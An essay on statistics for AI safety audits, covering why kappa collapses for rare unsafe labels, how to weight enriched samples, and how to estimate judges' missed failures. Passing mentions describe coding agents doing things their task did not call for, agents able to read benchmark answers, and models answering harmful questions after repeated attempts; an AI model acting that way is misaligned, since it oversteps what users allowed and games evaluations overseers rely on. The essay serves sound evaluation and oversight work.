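Both sides have a point, but they are answering different questions. Raw agreement measures how often a second rater would repeat the first rater's label. Safety auditors need to know whether a second rater would pick out the same unsafe outputs, and Vach and Kraemer's reading of kappa is the useful one for that.

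### Five other measures

Adjusted kappa, in full "prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa" or PABAK, sets chance agreement at 50%, as if both raters had tossed fair coins:

adjusted kappa = (p_o − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2p_o − 1

Adjusted kappa for the left eyes is 0.77, the same as the ordinary kappa of the hypothetical balanced table that Kowalska and colleagues constructed. Adjusted kappa therefore describes a balanced pool that nobody has rated. It also adds no information to raw agreement, because you can calculate either one from the other.

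Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. If π is the average share of responses that the two raters call unsafe, chance agreement is

p_e = 2π(1 − π)

AC1 is based on the assumption that raters guess only on some cases, and rarely when nearly all the labels are the same. Its chance-agreement term is at most 0.5 and falls towards zero as unsafe labels become rare, whereas the same term in Cohen's kappa rises towards 1. AC1 therefore stays close to raw agreement when unsafe labels are rare.

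But raters who give uniform labels may still be guessing. Two raters who label the same 200 outputs "safe" without reading any of them have an AC1 of 1.

Krippendorff's alpha keeps Cohen's general approach but pools the two raters' labels, as if both had tossed the same weighted coin. It also includes a small-sample correction. For two raters and N responses, the disagreement expected by chance is

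2π(1 − π) × 2N / (2N − 1)

and alpha is one minus the ratio of actual to expected disagreement. With 200 responses, the correction is only 400/399.

Positive agreement leaves out the responses that both raters call safe. If the raters share a unsafe labels, and rater A gives n_A in total and rater B gives n_B,

positive agreement = 2a / (n_A + n_B)

Positive agreement is the chance that, for a randomly chosen unsafe label, the other rater also called that response unsafe. It equals the F1 score used for classifiers. Negative agreement is the same calculation for the safe labels.

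The next table compares the measures on two sets of 200 responses. In the first set, both raters call the same response unsafe, and one rater also calls a second response unsafe. In the second set, each rater calls one response unsafe, but not the same one.

| Measure | One shared, one disputed | None shared, two disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Adjusted kappa | 0.990 | 0.980 |
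| AC1 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Negative agreement | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.664 | −0.005 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.665 | −0.003 |
| Positive agreement | 0.667 | 0 |

The first four measures hardly change between the columns, although the raters in the second column never agreed on an unsafe output. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that raw agreement is an average of positive and negative agreement, weighted by the shares of unsafe and safe labels. In the second column, positive agreement has a weight of 0.5%, so it barely affects raw agreement.

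Two disputed responses could be bad luck. But suppose each rater calls ten of the 200 responses unsafe, with no overlap. The 95% interval for positive agreement then runs from 0 to only 0.29 with 20 disputed responses, so the raters clearly mean different things by "unsafe". Adjusted kappa is still 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89.

Published comparisons contain tables like this. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, reports several disorders with a kappa of 0 and an AC1 between 0.86 and 0.89. Ten patients would give an AC1 of 0.890 if one rater diagnosed the disorder once and the other never did. The paper correctly observes that AC1 remained close to the percentage of agreement, but this is a drawback when the diagnosis is rare.

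The usual labels for kappa values, such as "substantial" and "almost perfect", do not apply to AC1, because AC1 is much higher than kappa for the same ratings when a label is rare. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that even kappas cannot be reliably compared across studies.

### Why kappa approaches positive agreement

Kappa, alpha and positive agreement are almost equal in the first column of the table, and a short proof shows why. The raters disagree on

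D = n_A + n_B − 2a

responses. If each tossed a coin weighted to their own label frequencies, they would both call n_A × n_B / N responses unsafe by chance, so the expected number of disagreements is

D_e = n_A + n_B − 2 × n_A × n_B / N

Kappa is one minus the ratio of the two:

κ = 1 − D / D_e

Now add responses that both raters call safe. N grows while n_A, n_B and a stay the same, so the last term of D_e shrinks to zero and

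κ → 1 − (n_A + n_B − 2a) / (n_A + n_B) = 2a / (n_A + n_B)

Kappa approaches positive agreement as the number of responses grows and the flag counts stay fixed. For the first column, D is 1 and D_e is 3 − 4/200 = 2.98, so kappa is 1 − 1/2.98 = 0.664. With 20,000 responses instead of 200, kappa would be 0.667.

George Hripcsak and Adam Rothschild published this result in 2005. They considered tasks such as marking phrases in a text, where the number of phrases the raters left unmarked is unknown. That number is needed to calculate kappa but not positive agreement, and they showed that kappa approaches positive agreement as the number grows. *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* derives the same limit for the case where all the disagreements go in one direction.

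At any prevalence, kappa is exactly positive agreement corrected for chance. If both raters call a share π of responses unsafe, random labelling would give a positive agreement of π, and

κ = (positive agreement − π) / (1 − π)

At 1% prevalence, a kappa of 0.60 corresponds to a positive agreement of 0.604, so correcting for chance hardly matters. It matters a great deal in a balanced pool such as the AIRBench validation, where 73 shared failures and 40 disputed ones among 200 responses give a positive agreement of 0.78. Chance alone would have produced about 0.46, and correcting for it gives a kappa of 0.60.

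This relation also limits one criticism of kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* reports that kappa tends to underestimate agreement on a rare category. Kappa is below positive agreement unless agreement is perfect, but when both raters call 1% of responses unsafe, the gap is at most about 0.01. If kappa is low in such a pool, the raters mostly flagged different responses as unsafe.

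Switching from kappa to positive agreement therefore changes very little for a rare label. It makes the result easier to explain, but the estimate still depends on the same few responses. A higher value from AC1 or adjusted kappa doesn't make up for the shortage of unsafe cases.

### How 2026 papers use the paradox

Three papers attribute low kappas to the paradox and point to a higher figure instead. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's behalf, do things the task did not call for. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to check whether the instructions in a jailbroken response would work. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to summarise Reddit posts about harm from AI.

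None of them reports the four counts, but the samples are small enough to work out most of the counts. Raw agreement gives the number of cases on which the raters disagreed, and kappa then shows how many cases both raters gave the rare label. That label is "violation" in the first two rows below and a finding of fault with the model's output in the others.

| Check | Both used the rare label | Only one did | Neither did | Kappa | Positive agreement on the rare label (95% interval) |
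|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues, environment integrity | 0 | 15 | 185 | −0.01 | 0 (0 to 0.36) |
| Do and colleagues, resource exhaustion | 0 | 13 | 187 | −0.02 | 0 (0 to 0.40) |
| Wu and colleagues, order of steps | 1 | 3 | 14 | 0.341 | 0.40 (0.01 to 0.89) |
| Rowe and colleagues, factual summaries | 2 | 8 | 90 | 0.292 | 0.33 (0.05 to 0.71) |
| Rowe and colleagues, complete summaries | 1 | 7 | 92 | 0.190 | 0.22 (0.01 to 0.69) |

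The low kappa in the first two rows is not a quirk of the formula. Do and colleagues had three people label 200 agent runs and compared their majority verdict on each run with the verdicts of three model judges. They describe the judges' agreement with people as strong for environment integrity (e.g. not installing unnecessary software) and resource exhaustion (e.g. repeating a failing command). Gemini 3 Flash, the judge they chose, agreed with people on 92.5% and 93.5% of runs, respectively.

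If the kappas and percentages come from the same 200 labels, the figures for all three judges together also show how many violations people found.

| | Environment integrity | Resource exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| Violations according to people | 1 | 3 |
| Flagged by Gemini 3 Flash (confirmed by people) | 14 (0) | 10 (0) |
| Flagged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (confirmed by people) | 3 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Flagged by DeepSeek V3.2 (confirmed by people) | 51 (0) | 105 (2) |

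Gemini 3 Flash missed all four violations, and people rejected all 24 of its flags. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with people on 99.5% of runs for environment integrity and 98.5% for resource exhaustion, more than any of the three models did. For Gemini's environment-integrity verdicts, adjusted kappa would be 0.85 and AC1 would be 0.92.

This matters for one of the paper's headline findings, that an agent compromised its environment in 53% of runs on one type of task, because that figure comes from Gemini's flags. None of 14 flags were confirmed, so the 95% interval for the share of flags that are real goes up to only 23%, although the share could differ for that agent and task. Gemini did much better at checking whether agents had read the right files, with a kappa of 0.85, so the problem is specific to the two rare violations.

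Do and colleagues say that the disagreements were mostly in runs with very long logs. Different instructions may also have contributed. The human annotators had instructions to label ambiguous cases of resource use as no violation and not to count routine edits to the requested file against environment integrity. The judge's prompts contained neither rule. Giving the judge the same instructions and labelling its flags again would test this with little effort.

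*High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that nearly all cases may end up under one label either because the outcome really is that common or because at least one rater favours that label. High raw agreement doesn't show which. The four counts would at least have shown that people found one violation while the judge flagged 14.

In the audit by Wu and colleagues, two annotators judged whether the model had correctly identified which steps of a procedure must come before others. One annotator found four mistakes in 18 outputs, and the other found only one of those four. Wu and colleagues report an adjusted kappa of 0.666, call it "substantial", and take it as confirmation that the kappa of 0.341 understates the true agreement. But the adjusted kappa is just twice the raw agreement of 83.3%, minus one, so it adds no evidence beyond the raw agreement.

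A larger audit in the same paper supports the lower figure. Three annotators checked 41 outputs of this kind, and pairs of them agreed 76.5% of the time, which makes adjusted kappa 0.53. The majority judged only three outputs incorrect, so at most nine pairs of judgments could have agreed on "incorrect", while about 28 pairs disagreed. Positive agreement on "incorrect" was therefore at most about 0.4. Wu and colleagues call this the least consistent part of their method, and they present both audits as small internal checks.

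Rowe and colleagues report AC1 alongside kappa because they consider AC1 robust to skewed labels. Two researchers marked the model's output as right or wrong. For three features of the posts, each checked on 8 to 14 posts, kappa was 0 and AC1 was between 0.68 and 0.86. In each case, one researcher found no mistakes, and the other found a total of six across the three features.

For the 100 summaries, AC1 ranks the two checks in the wrong order if the aim is to measure agreement about faults. It is higher for completeness (0.923) than for factuality (0.910), but the researchers agreed less often about which summaries were incomplete than about which were inaccurate.

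The labels still support the paper's main use of them, which was to show that most summaries were good. After discussing their disagreements, Rowe and colleagues judged 96% of the summaries complete. The figure would have been 92% if they had counted every disputed summary as incomplete, and 99% if they had counted none as incomplete. A safety audit is more concerned with the failure rate, which the same disagreements would put anywhere from 1% to 8%.

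Setting kappa aside is sometimes reasonable. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five model judges sort 6,675 malicious requests into requests for working code and requests for knowledge. Kappa was −0.081 for RedCode, one of the eight collections. All five judges labeled 100 of its 160 prompts "code", and only one judge chose "knowledge" on each of the other 60, so no two judges gave the same prompt the rare label.

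That does little harm, because Young and Moody want to know whether the prompts ask for code, and at least four of five judges said so every time. The judges also distinguished the two kinds of request when both were common, with a kappa of 0.767 over all the collections. The paper recommends average raw agreement as the reliability measure for skewed collections. That works when the common label is the one of interest, but it would work poorly for an audit looking for the rare one.

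### What to report

A team should publish all four counts: how many responses both raters called unsafe, how many only the first did, how many only the second did, and how many neither did. Readers can calculate any of the measures from these, including ones the team did not choose. If the team reports only a percentage and a kappa, readers have to reconstruct the counts, and in larger samples rounding often makes that impossible.

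The team can then report positive agreement with its interval, using the exact interval described earlier for kappa and its conversion, 2q/(1 + q). For the first of the two small tables, the report would state that both raters flagged one response, rater A alone flagged one, rater B alone flagged none and neither flagged 198, giving a positive agreement of 0.67 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.99). Readers would not take this result as validation of the labels, but they might well take an AC1 of 0.995 that way.

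Positive agreement does not show which rater flags more. It is 0.5 when two raters flag 20 responses each and agree on ten, and also when one flags ten and the other flags those ten plus 20 more. In the second case, the rater who flags more is probably applying a broader definition, and reading the 20 extra responses should show what it is. When one rater is a judge and the other is a human panel, the judge's sensitivity and precision measure missed failures and false flags separately, and are more useful than positive agreement, which combines them.

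With three or more raters, the team can count pairs of ratings, as in the larger audit by Wu and colleagues. Pairs on the same response are not independent, so the exact interval no longer applies. If there are enough flagged responses, the team can instead use a bootstrap that resamples whole responses.

Kappa is still worth reporting for a balanced set, where much of the positive agreement could be due to chance. For a random sample of traffic, reporting it alongside the counts does no harm. If neither rater flags anything, positive agreement and kappa are both undefined, and the team should say so.

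## Drawing an enriched sample and weighting it back

When one output in 1,000 is unsafe, a random sample gives raters almost no cases they might disagree on, and a balanced set built elsewhere is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. A team can instead draw an enriched sample from that traffic, provided it knows each output's chance of being selected. It then weights each labelled output by the inverse of that chance, so that the output also represents similar ones that nobody read. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general method in 1952.

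### The procedure

1. Run the judge on every output in the pool and save its verdicts.
2. Split the outputs into a flagged and an unflagged group, and count both.
3. Draw a random sample from each group and record the sampling rate.
4. Remove the verdicts, shuffle the two samples together and have two raters label them independently.
5. Count each labelled output by the inverse of its sampling rate.

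The audit needs a sample of unflagged outputs, even though almost all of them will be safe. A team that reads only flagged outputs can estimate the precision of the flags but learns nothing about the failures the judge missed.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) gives an example in which 950 of every 1,000 items are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are clear defects, and the validation set contains 40 of each. After weighting, one error on a routine item counts as much as about 48 errors on defects. A team auditing real traffic can't sort outputs into safe and unsafe before anyone has labelled them, so it has to use the judge's verdict or score to form the groups.

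Weighting cannot account for outputs that had no chance of being selected. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 models take harmful actions when they can operate software, with requests in five languages. One of the researchers labelled 83 responses, chosen by the judge's verdict, and the team weighted them to represent 16,822. All 83 were in Portuguese, so the weights could not correct for any difference in how the judge handled the other four languages.

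Raters should not see the judge's verdicts, because a rater who knows that the judge flagged a response may look for a reason to agree. Shuffling matters for the same reason, since a rater who receives only flagged outputs will soon guess what they have in common. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gave its experts sheets that showed neither the judge's label nor the name of the model. It spread the sample evenly over the judge's score levels and did not weight it back, so it presents its figures as describing only the sample.

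### The weighted estimates

Suppose the judge flags N_F outputs and leaves N_U unflagged. The raters label n_F and n_U of them, and find u_F and u_U unsafe. The estimated numbers of unsafe outputs in the two groups are

T_F = N_F × u_F / n_F

T_U = N_U × u_U / n_U

and these give

prevalence = (T_F + T_U) / (N_F + N_U)

judge's sensitivity = T_F / (T_F + T_U)

The precision of flags is u_F / n_F and needs no weights, because all flagged outputs had the same chance of selection. Recall (sensitivity) does need weights when the sampling rate depends on the judge's verdict. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports precision and recall instead of accuracy because its sample deliberately over-represented rare cases.

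To estimate kappa between the raters, the team fills in the usual two-by-two table with sums of weights instead of counts of responses. Each flagged response adds N_F / n_F to its cell, and each unflagged one adds N_U / n_U. The team then applies the ordinary kappa formula to the weighted table.

The confidence interval must still reflect how many outputs people read. *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities* (Van Zaane, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a medical test. Of 40 patients with a disease, 30 test positive, as do 100 of 400 patients without it, so 30 of the 130 positive results (23%) are correct. If researchers test only 40 of the 400 patients without the disease and find ten false positives, counting each false positive ten times gives the same 23%. But they have seen only 40 positive results, so an interval based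 on 130 would be too narrow.

In simulations, van Zaane and colleagues compared six ways of calculating the confidence interval and preferred the bootstrap, but the disease they studied affected 5% to 20% of patients. If an audit's unflagged sample contains no unsafe output, the bootstrap interval for the number of misses has zero width, and the interval for kappa can too. The team should therefore use an exact confidence limit for the unflagged outputs.

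### A million outputs and 200 labels

Suppose a pool of 1,000,000 outputs contains 1,000 unsafe ones. The judge flags 90% of the unsafe outputs and 0.5% of the safe ones, so it flags 900 unsafe outputs and 4,995 safe ones. The team labels 100 flagged outputs and 100 unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the pool | 5,895 | 994,105 |
| Unsafe outputs | 900 (15%) | 100 (0.01%) |
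| Outputs labelled | 100 | 100 |
| Unsafe outputs expected among them | 15 | 0.01 |
| Outputs that each label represents | 59 | 9,941 |

If 15 of the 100 outputs in the flagged sample are unsafe, the estimated number of unsafe flagged outputs is 884, with an exact 95% interval of about 510 to 1,390. From this, the team can conclude that at least one output in 2,000 is unsafe. By contrast, a random sample of 200 from the whole pool would have contained no unsafe output about 82% of the time.

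The unflagged sample will contain no unsafe output about 99% of the time, and the formula will then give the judge a sensitivity of 100%. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that recall can also misleadingly appear perfect in searches of legal documents, where people sample the documents that a search did not retrieve. By the rule of three, 100 clean labels are still consistent with 3% of the unflagged outputs being unsafe. That would be about 29,800 missed failures in this pool, so the team can conclude only that the judge's sensitivity is above about 3%.

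The upper limit on the failure rate is also weak, because the unflagged outputs alone could add about three percentage points to it. That is twice the 1.5% limit from a random sample of 200 with no failures.

In the remaining 1% of audits, the raters find an unsafe output among the 100 unflagged ones. Weighting makes it count as 9,941, so the estimated total rises from 884 to about 10,800, nearly 11 times the true number. The estimated sensitivity drops to 8%, whereas the unweighted figure would be 15 out of 16, or 94%. The weighted estimate is correct on average over many audits, but hardly any audit produces an estimate close to the truth.

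Weighted kappa is just as unstable. Suppose the raters agree on 13 unsafe outputs in the flagged sample, disagree on four (each rater calls two of them unsafe), and call all 100 unflagged outputs safe. The weighted kappa is 0.87. If one rater called a single unflagged output unsafe, it would fall to 0.13, while the unweighted kappa would fall only from 0.86 to 0.83. Rare disagreements also carried large weights in Bonás and colleagues' 83 labels, so the interval for their weighted rate ran from 4.89% to 24.08%.

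To show that the judge's sensitivity is at least 80%, the team must rule out more than 225 misses, since 900 / (900 + 225) is 0.80. To do that, it must label about 13,300 unflagged outputs and find no failures. A sample of that size would contain 1.3 of the 100 missed failures on average, so the judge would fail this test in about three audits out of four, even though it catches 90% of failures.

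For an 80% chance of passing, the team would need to label about 64,000 unflagged outputs and could accept up to eight failures among them. This assumes the team already knows precisely how many flagged outputs are unsafe. A random sample of the whole pool would need roughly 83,000 labels. Splitting the pool therefore saves little work when the aim is to measure sensitivity, because the failures the judge missed are scattered among almost a million safe outputs.

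### How to divide the labels

The best division of labels depends on what the team wants to estimate. To estimate the precision of flags or measure rater agreement, the team should label only flagged outputs. If 15% of flagged outputs are unsafe and the true kappa is 0.6, each rater needs to label about 490 of them for a confidence interval on kappa with a half-width of 0.1, compared with about 65,000 outputs from random traffic. The team should report this kappa as agreement on flagged outputs, which are probably harder to judge than most traffic.

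For prevalence, statisticians make each group's share of the labels proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. If a share p of a group is unsafe, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In the example, this gives

flagged: 5,895 × 0.360 ≈ 2,120

unflagged: 994,105 × 0.0100 ≈ 9,970

so about 18% of the labels should go to flagged outputs and 82% to unflagged ones. With this division, about 14,000 labels are enough to estimate the number of unsafe outputs to within 20%, while a random sample would need about 96,000. Even then, the unflagged sample would contain only about one failure on average, so the team should calculate an exact limit for that group.

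This calculation requires the miss rate, which the team doesn't know. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) suggests labelling a few cases from each group first, estimating the standard deviations from them and dividing the remaining labels accordingly, but warns that a small first round can lead to a poor division. When failures are rare, the first 100 unflagged cases labelled will almost certainly include none. The estimated standard deviation for that group is then zero, so the formula assigns all the remaining labels to the flagged group. It is safer to assume a plausible miss rate, such as one in 10,000.

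*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that sampling each group at its own rate saves the most human reviews when the judge predicts people's ratings well in one large group and poorly in another. Natural traffic roughly fits this description. In the paper's example, the most efficient design assigns fewer human reviews where the judge is more reliable. Doing the same for rare failures can be a mistake, because the unflagged group is so large that even a tiny miss rate can add up to a significant number of missed failures.

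Many judges give a score, which a team can use to divide the groups more finely. The team can then set a higher sampling rate for outputs that were nearly flagged than for obviously harmless ones. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) presents a method that updates each item's chance of selection after every batch of labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform-safety system that uses a model to sample content, then reweights the labels to estimate the daily violation rate. A language model supplies those labels, so its mistakes affect the estimate.

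These designs improve the odds of finding misses if the score still carries some information below the threshold. They don't help find an unsafe output that the judge scores as completely harmless. Such an output is unlikely to be selected, and if it is, it gets a very large weight.

### Scanning transcripts for broken tests

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) applied two-group sampling to real material. The researchers looked for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as a correct answer left where the agent could read it. They instructed GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to scan transcripts (records of what an agent did) for four kinds of flaw. People graded each flaw from 0 to 3, and a grade of 2 or more counted as a violation.

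The researchers calculated that they would need about 75 clean transcripts to rule out a violation rate above 5%, if people recognise 80% of violations. About 200 transcripts would be enough to estimate the violation rate with an interval half-width below five percentage points for rates under 10%.

Estimating sensitivity required the largest sample. The researchers aimed for about 100 confirmed violations, which they expected to give a confidence interval with a half-width of 8.5 percentage points for a sensitivity of 85% (the usual formula gives 7). At a violation rate of 10%, they would have to grade about 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts to find that many.

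They therefore aimed to grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and weighted each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection. The table shows the results for the GPT-5.4 scanner.

| Flaw | Transcripts scanned | Graded by people | Violations confirmed | Caught by the scanner | Weighted sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 1,081 | 333 | 62 | 52 (84%) | 0.70 (0.58–0.84) |
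| Unclear answer format | 895 | 163 | 20 | 14 (70%) | 0.25 (0.13–0.51) |
| Answer easy to guess | 256 | 79 | 19 | 18 (95%) | 0.93 (0.80–1.00) |
| Broken tools | 895 | 167 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 0.74 (0.42–1.00) |

For unclear answer formats, weighting reduced the scanner's sensitivity from 70% in the raw counts to 25%. The scanner caught 14 of the 20 violations in the graded sample, but the six it missed came from large unflagged groups and represented about three times as many violations as the 14 it caught.

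None of the four flaws reached the target of 100 confirmed violations. For broken tools, the estimate depends heavily on one missed transcript, and the data are compatible both with a scanner that misses no violations and with one that misses more than half. Yet the weighted figures imply that these flaws affected about 3% to 20% of the transcripts, at least 30 times the rate in the million-output example.

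An interval can also be too narrow. In the material the researchers used to develop the scanners, GPT-5.4 caught all ten confirmed cases of guessable answers, and the paper reports a sensitivity of 1.00 with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00. An exact interval for ten out of ten would start at 0.69, even before allowing for the weights.

The people who graded the test transcripts could see the scanner's output. This probably helped them, because transcripts are long and some flaws were hard to find without it. But it may also have led them to defer to that output, which would make the scanner look better than it is.

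The graders saw the scanners' output on the test transcripts but not on the development transcripts, and seeing it may have raised agreement. For unclear answer formats, a version of kappa designed for ordered grades was 0.19 between people and GPT-5.4 on the development transcripts and 0.74 on the test transcripts. The two sets came from partly different benchmarks, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from showing the graders the output. A team could have raters record a blind label to measure agreement, then show them the judge's reasoning and let them record a second label to help find failures that people overlook.

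### Looking for misses in five million police reports

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used blinded readers and looked for cases about as rare as those in the million-output example. They searched 5,018,079 Texas police crash narratives for mentions of a pregnant person involved in the crash. Their final estimate was 5,467 such narratives, or about one in 900.

A word search flagged 6,840 narratives, and a model classified all of them and confirmed 5,333. The researchers then drew a sample for people to check, with extra cases where the model's classification was uncertain, and weighted the results to represent all the flagged narratives. These reviewers saw only the text, in shuffled order. The model's weighted sensitivity was 0.999, with an interval from 0.997 to 1.000, but this applies only to narratives the word search had flagged. The interval came from resampling,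 so it is probably a little too narrow.

Two readers labelled 229 of the narratives and reached a kappa of 0.944. The kappa excludes the 17 narratives on which at least one reader was unsure, and it describes the enriched sample rather than the whole collection. The readers gave opposite answers on five narratives, and the model's output was uncertain for all five.

To estimate how many cases the word search had missed, Rafe and Das used the model, a better judge than the search, to screen 499,306 randomly chosen unflagged narratives. People then had to check only the 45 narratives it labeled positive. They checked 42 and confirmed 14, which implies about 148 missed cases in the whole collection.

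The same approach would be practical in the million-output example. A second judge could read 100,000 of the unflagged outputs, about ten of which would be unsafe. If it also wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe outputs, people would need to check about 500 flagged outputs, compared with labelling 13,300 unflagged outputs for the clean-sample test. The estimate would count only the misses that the second judge recognised.

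Rafe and Das concluded that random reading could not solve this problem, because no sample of practical size would contain enough missed cases. They concentrated on the unflagged narratives with the highest model scores. People read all 546 that scored 0.10 or above and samples of those that scored lower, 1,446 in total. They found no pregnancies but could not decide one case. This put an upper limit of about 133 on further cases statewide among narratives whose scores showed any uncertainty.

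The remaining 456,920 narratives all had the lowest possible score. A search for 27 additional words, such as "maternity" and "midwife", matched two of them, and neither described a pregnancy. This is good evidence that few, if any, pregnancies were missed, because people use a limited vocabulary to describe pregnancy. Unsafe outputs have no comparable vocabulary, so an answer that gives dangerous help in ordinary technical language may contain no suspicious word, and both judges may give it their lowest score.

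### Other ways to find unsafe cases

Adding a second judge to the initial screening can help a lot if the two judges make different mistakes. Suppose a second judge in the million-output example has the same error rates as the first, and their errors are independent. Together they miss only ten of the 1,000 unsafe outputs. To show that their combined sensitivity is at least 80%, the team then needs to label about 12,000 unflagged outputs and find none unsafe, and it has an 89% chance of doing so. If both judges miss the same 100 outputs, the chance is still only about a quarter.

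In the transcript study, the sensitivity for unclear answer formats was 0.25 for GPT-5.4 and 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Flagging a transcript when either scanner flagged it raised sensitivity to 0.61, but also produced more false flags than either scanner alone.

If two judges miss failures independently, a team can estimate how many both miss from the overlap between their flags. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by catching animals twice. If both judges catch the same 810 failures and each catches 90 that the other misses, the estimate is 90 × 90 / 810, or ten, which is correct for independent judges. But if they catch the same 900 and miss the same 100, the formula gives zero. Rafe and Das name independence between sources among the assumptions most likely to fail in this method.

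Red-team prompts, which testers write to provoke failures, quickly produce unsafe outputs. These outputs are useful for training raters and for checking whether a judge detects a known kind of failure. But no one knows how likely each prompt was to appear in traffic, so there is no sampling rate to weight by. The judge may also catch a smaller share of the subtler failures in traffic than of the failures these prompts provoke.

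Synthetic cases have a similar weakness. Mohl and colleagues had few clear violations in their development transcripts, so they created some by changing the tasks, for example by giving the agent the correct solution. The agent often ignored the solution and did the work honestly, sometimes failing the task. When the researchers told the agent to reveal that it had the answer, the scanners almost always detected this, but these transcripts were much less realistic. The researchers used the synthetic transcripts only to develop the scanners and left them out of the reported results.

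### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Importance sampling produces unsafe outputs whose weights are known. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely and draw responses from this less safe version. Each harmful response then counts by the ratio

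weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

If the original model would write a response with probability one in a billion and the altered one with probability one in a million, the response counts as 0.001. The average of these weights, with harmless responses counted as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate on that prompt.

Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to estimate how often a model responds harmfully. They could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. At that rate, 500 responses drawn by ordinary sampling would include a harmful one only about 5% of the time. Such rare failures matter because they add up over repeated attempts. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when asked each one once, but after 10,000 attempts per question,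 it had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator often can't use it. It also uses an automatic judge to decide which responses are harmful. People could label a sample of the responses instead, but a kind of harm that the alteration doesn't make more common would still be rare in that sample, and each case would have a large sampling weight.

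In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many responses at once without altering the model. They pause at intervals and group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to become harmful. They then copy some of the likelier ones and drop some from crowded groups, keeping each group's total weight the same. If two unfinished responses with a combined weight of 0.02 become ten, each of the ten has a weight of 0.002.

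The estimate is correct on average for any grouping, although poor grouping makes it less precise. Auditors can reuse the same responses if they change the definition of a harmful output. Like importance sampling, though, the method works on one fixed prompt and relies on an automatic score.

Prompts in traffic vary widely, and small changes in wording can have large effects. Angell and colleagues had a separate model reword harmful questions without trying to make them more persuasive. For one question, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate across all the ways people ask the question.

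In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to as many as 1,000 times more prompts. This can warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear after release. The forecast depends on test prompts that resemble what users will ask, and it does not measure whether raters or judges would recognise the failure.

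## Carrying labelling mistakes into the reported failure rate

The weighted estimates assume that the raters' labels are correct. In the pool of a million outputs, the judge leaves 994,105 unflagged, and only 100 of those are unsafe. If raters read all of them and wrongly label 1% of the safe ones unsafe, they add about 9,900 false misses to the 100 real ones. If they also mislabel safe flagged outputs at the same rate, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the judge's estimated sensitivity falls from 90% to about 9%.

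The weights magnify these mistakes in a small sample. A rater with a 1% false-positive rate who reads 100 unflagged outputs has about a 63% chance of making at least one false positive, and each false positive counts as 9,941 failures after weighting. The same rater would wrongly mark about 133 outputs in the sample of 13,300 that was supposed to contain no failures. To have a 90% chance of reading 13,300 safe outputs without a false positive, a rater would need a false-positive rate of no more than about 1 in 126,000.

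Labelling unsafe outputs as safe distorts the results less than the reverse mistake. If raters recognise only 80% of unsafe outputs, the estimated number of failures falls from 1,000 to 800, but the judge's estimated sensitivity stays at 90%. That estimate rises only if raters find the failures the judge missed harder to recognise than the ones it caught. If they recognise 90% of the flagged failures and 50% of the unflagged ones, it rises to 94%.

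### The same problem in legal document review

Lawyers who search company records face a similar task. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's request, and a court can penalise a party for producing too few or too many. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) describes a common procedure in which a keyword search narrows the collection and lawyers read the documents that match. The relevant documents that the search missed are scattered among a huge number of unmatched ones, much as the unsafe outputs that a judge missed are scattered among the unflagged outputs.

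In *Assessor Error in Stratified Evaluation* (2010), Webber and colleagues found that reviewers' mistakes were generally a larger source of inaccuracy than sampling error. Their data came from the Legal Track of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Participants there could appeal a label to an authority on the request, who made the decision. Appeals uncovered many mistakes, but the process was expensive to carry out in full and introduced bias when it was incomplete.

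A safety audit could easily have the same bias. A developer has good reason to dispute an "unsafe" label on its own model's output but little reason to dispute a "safe" one, so if no one else can appeal, the reported failure rate can only go down.

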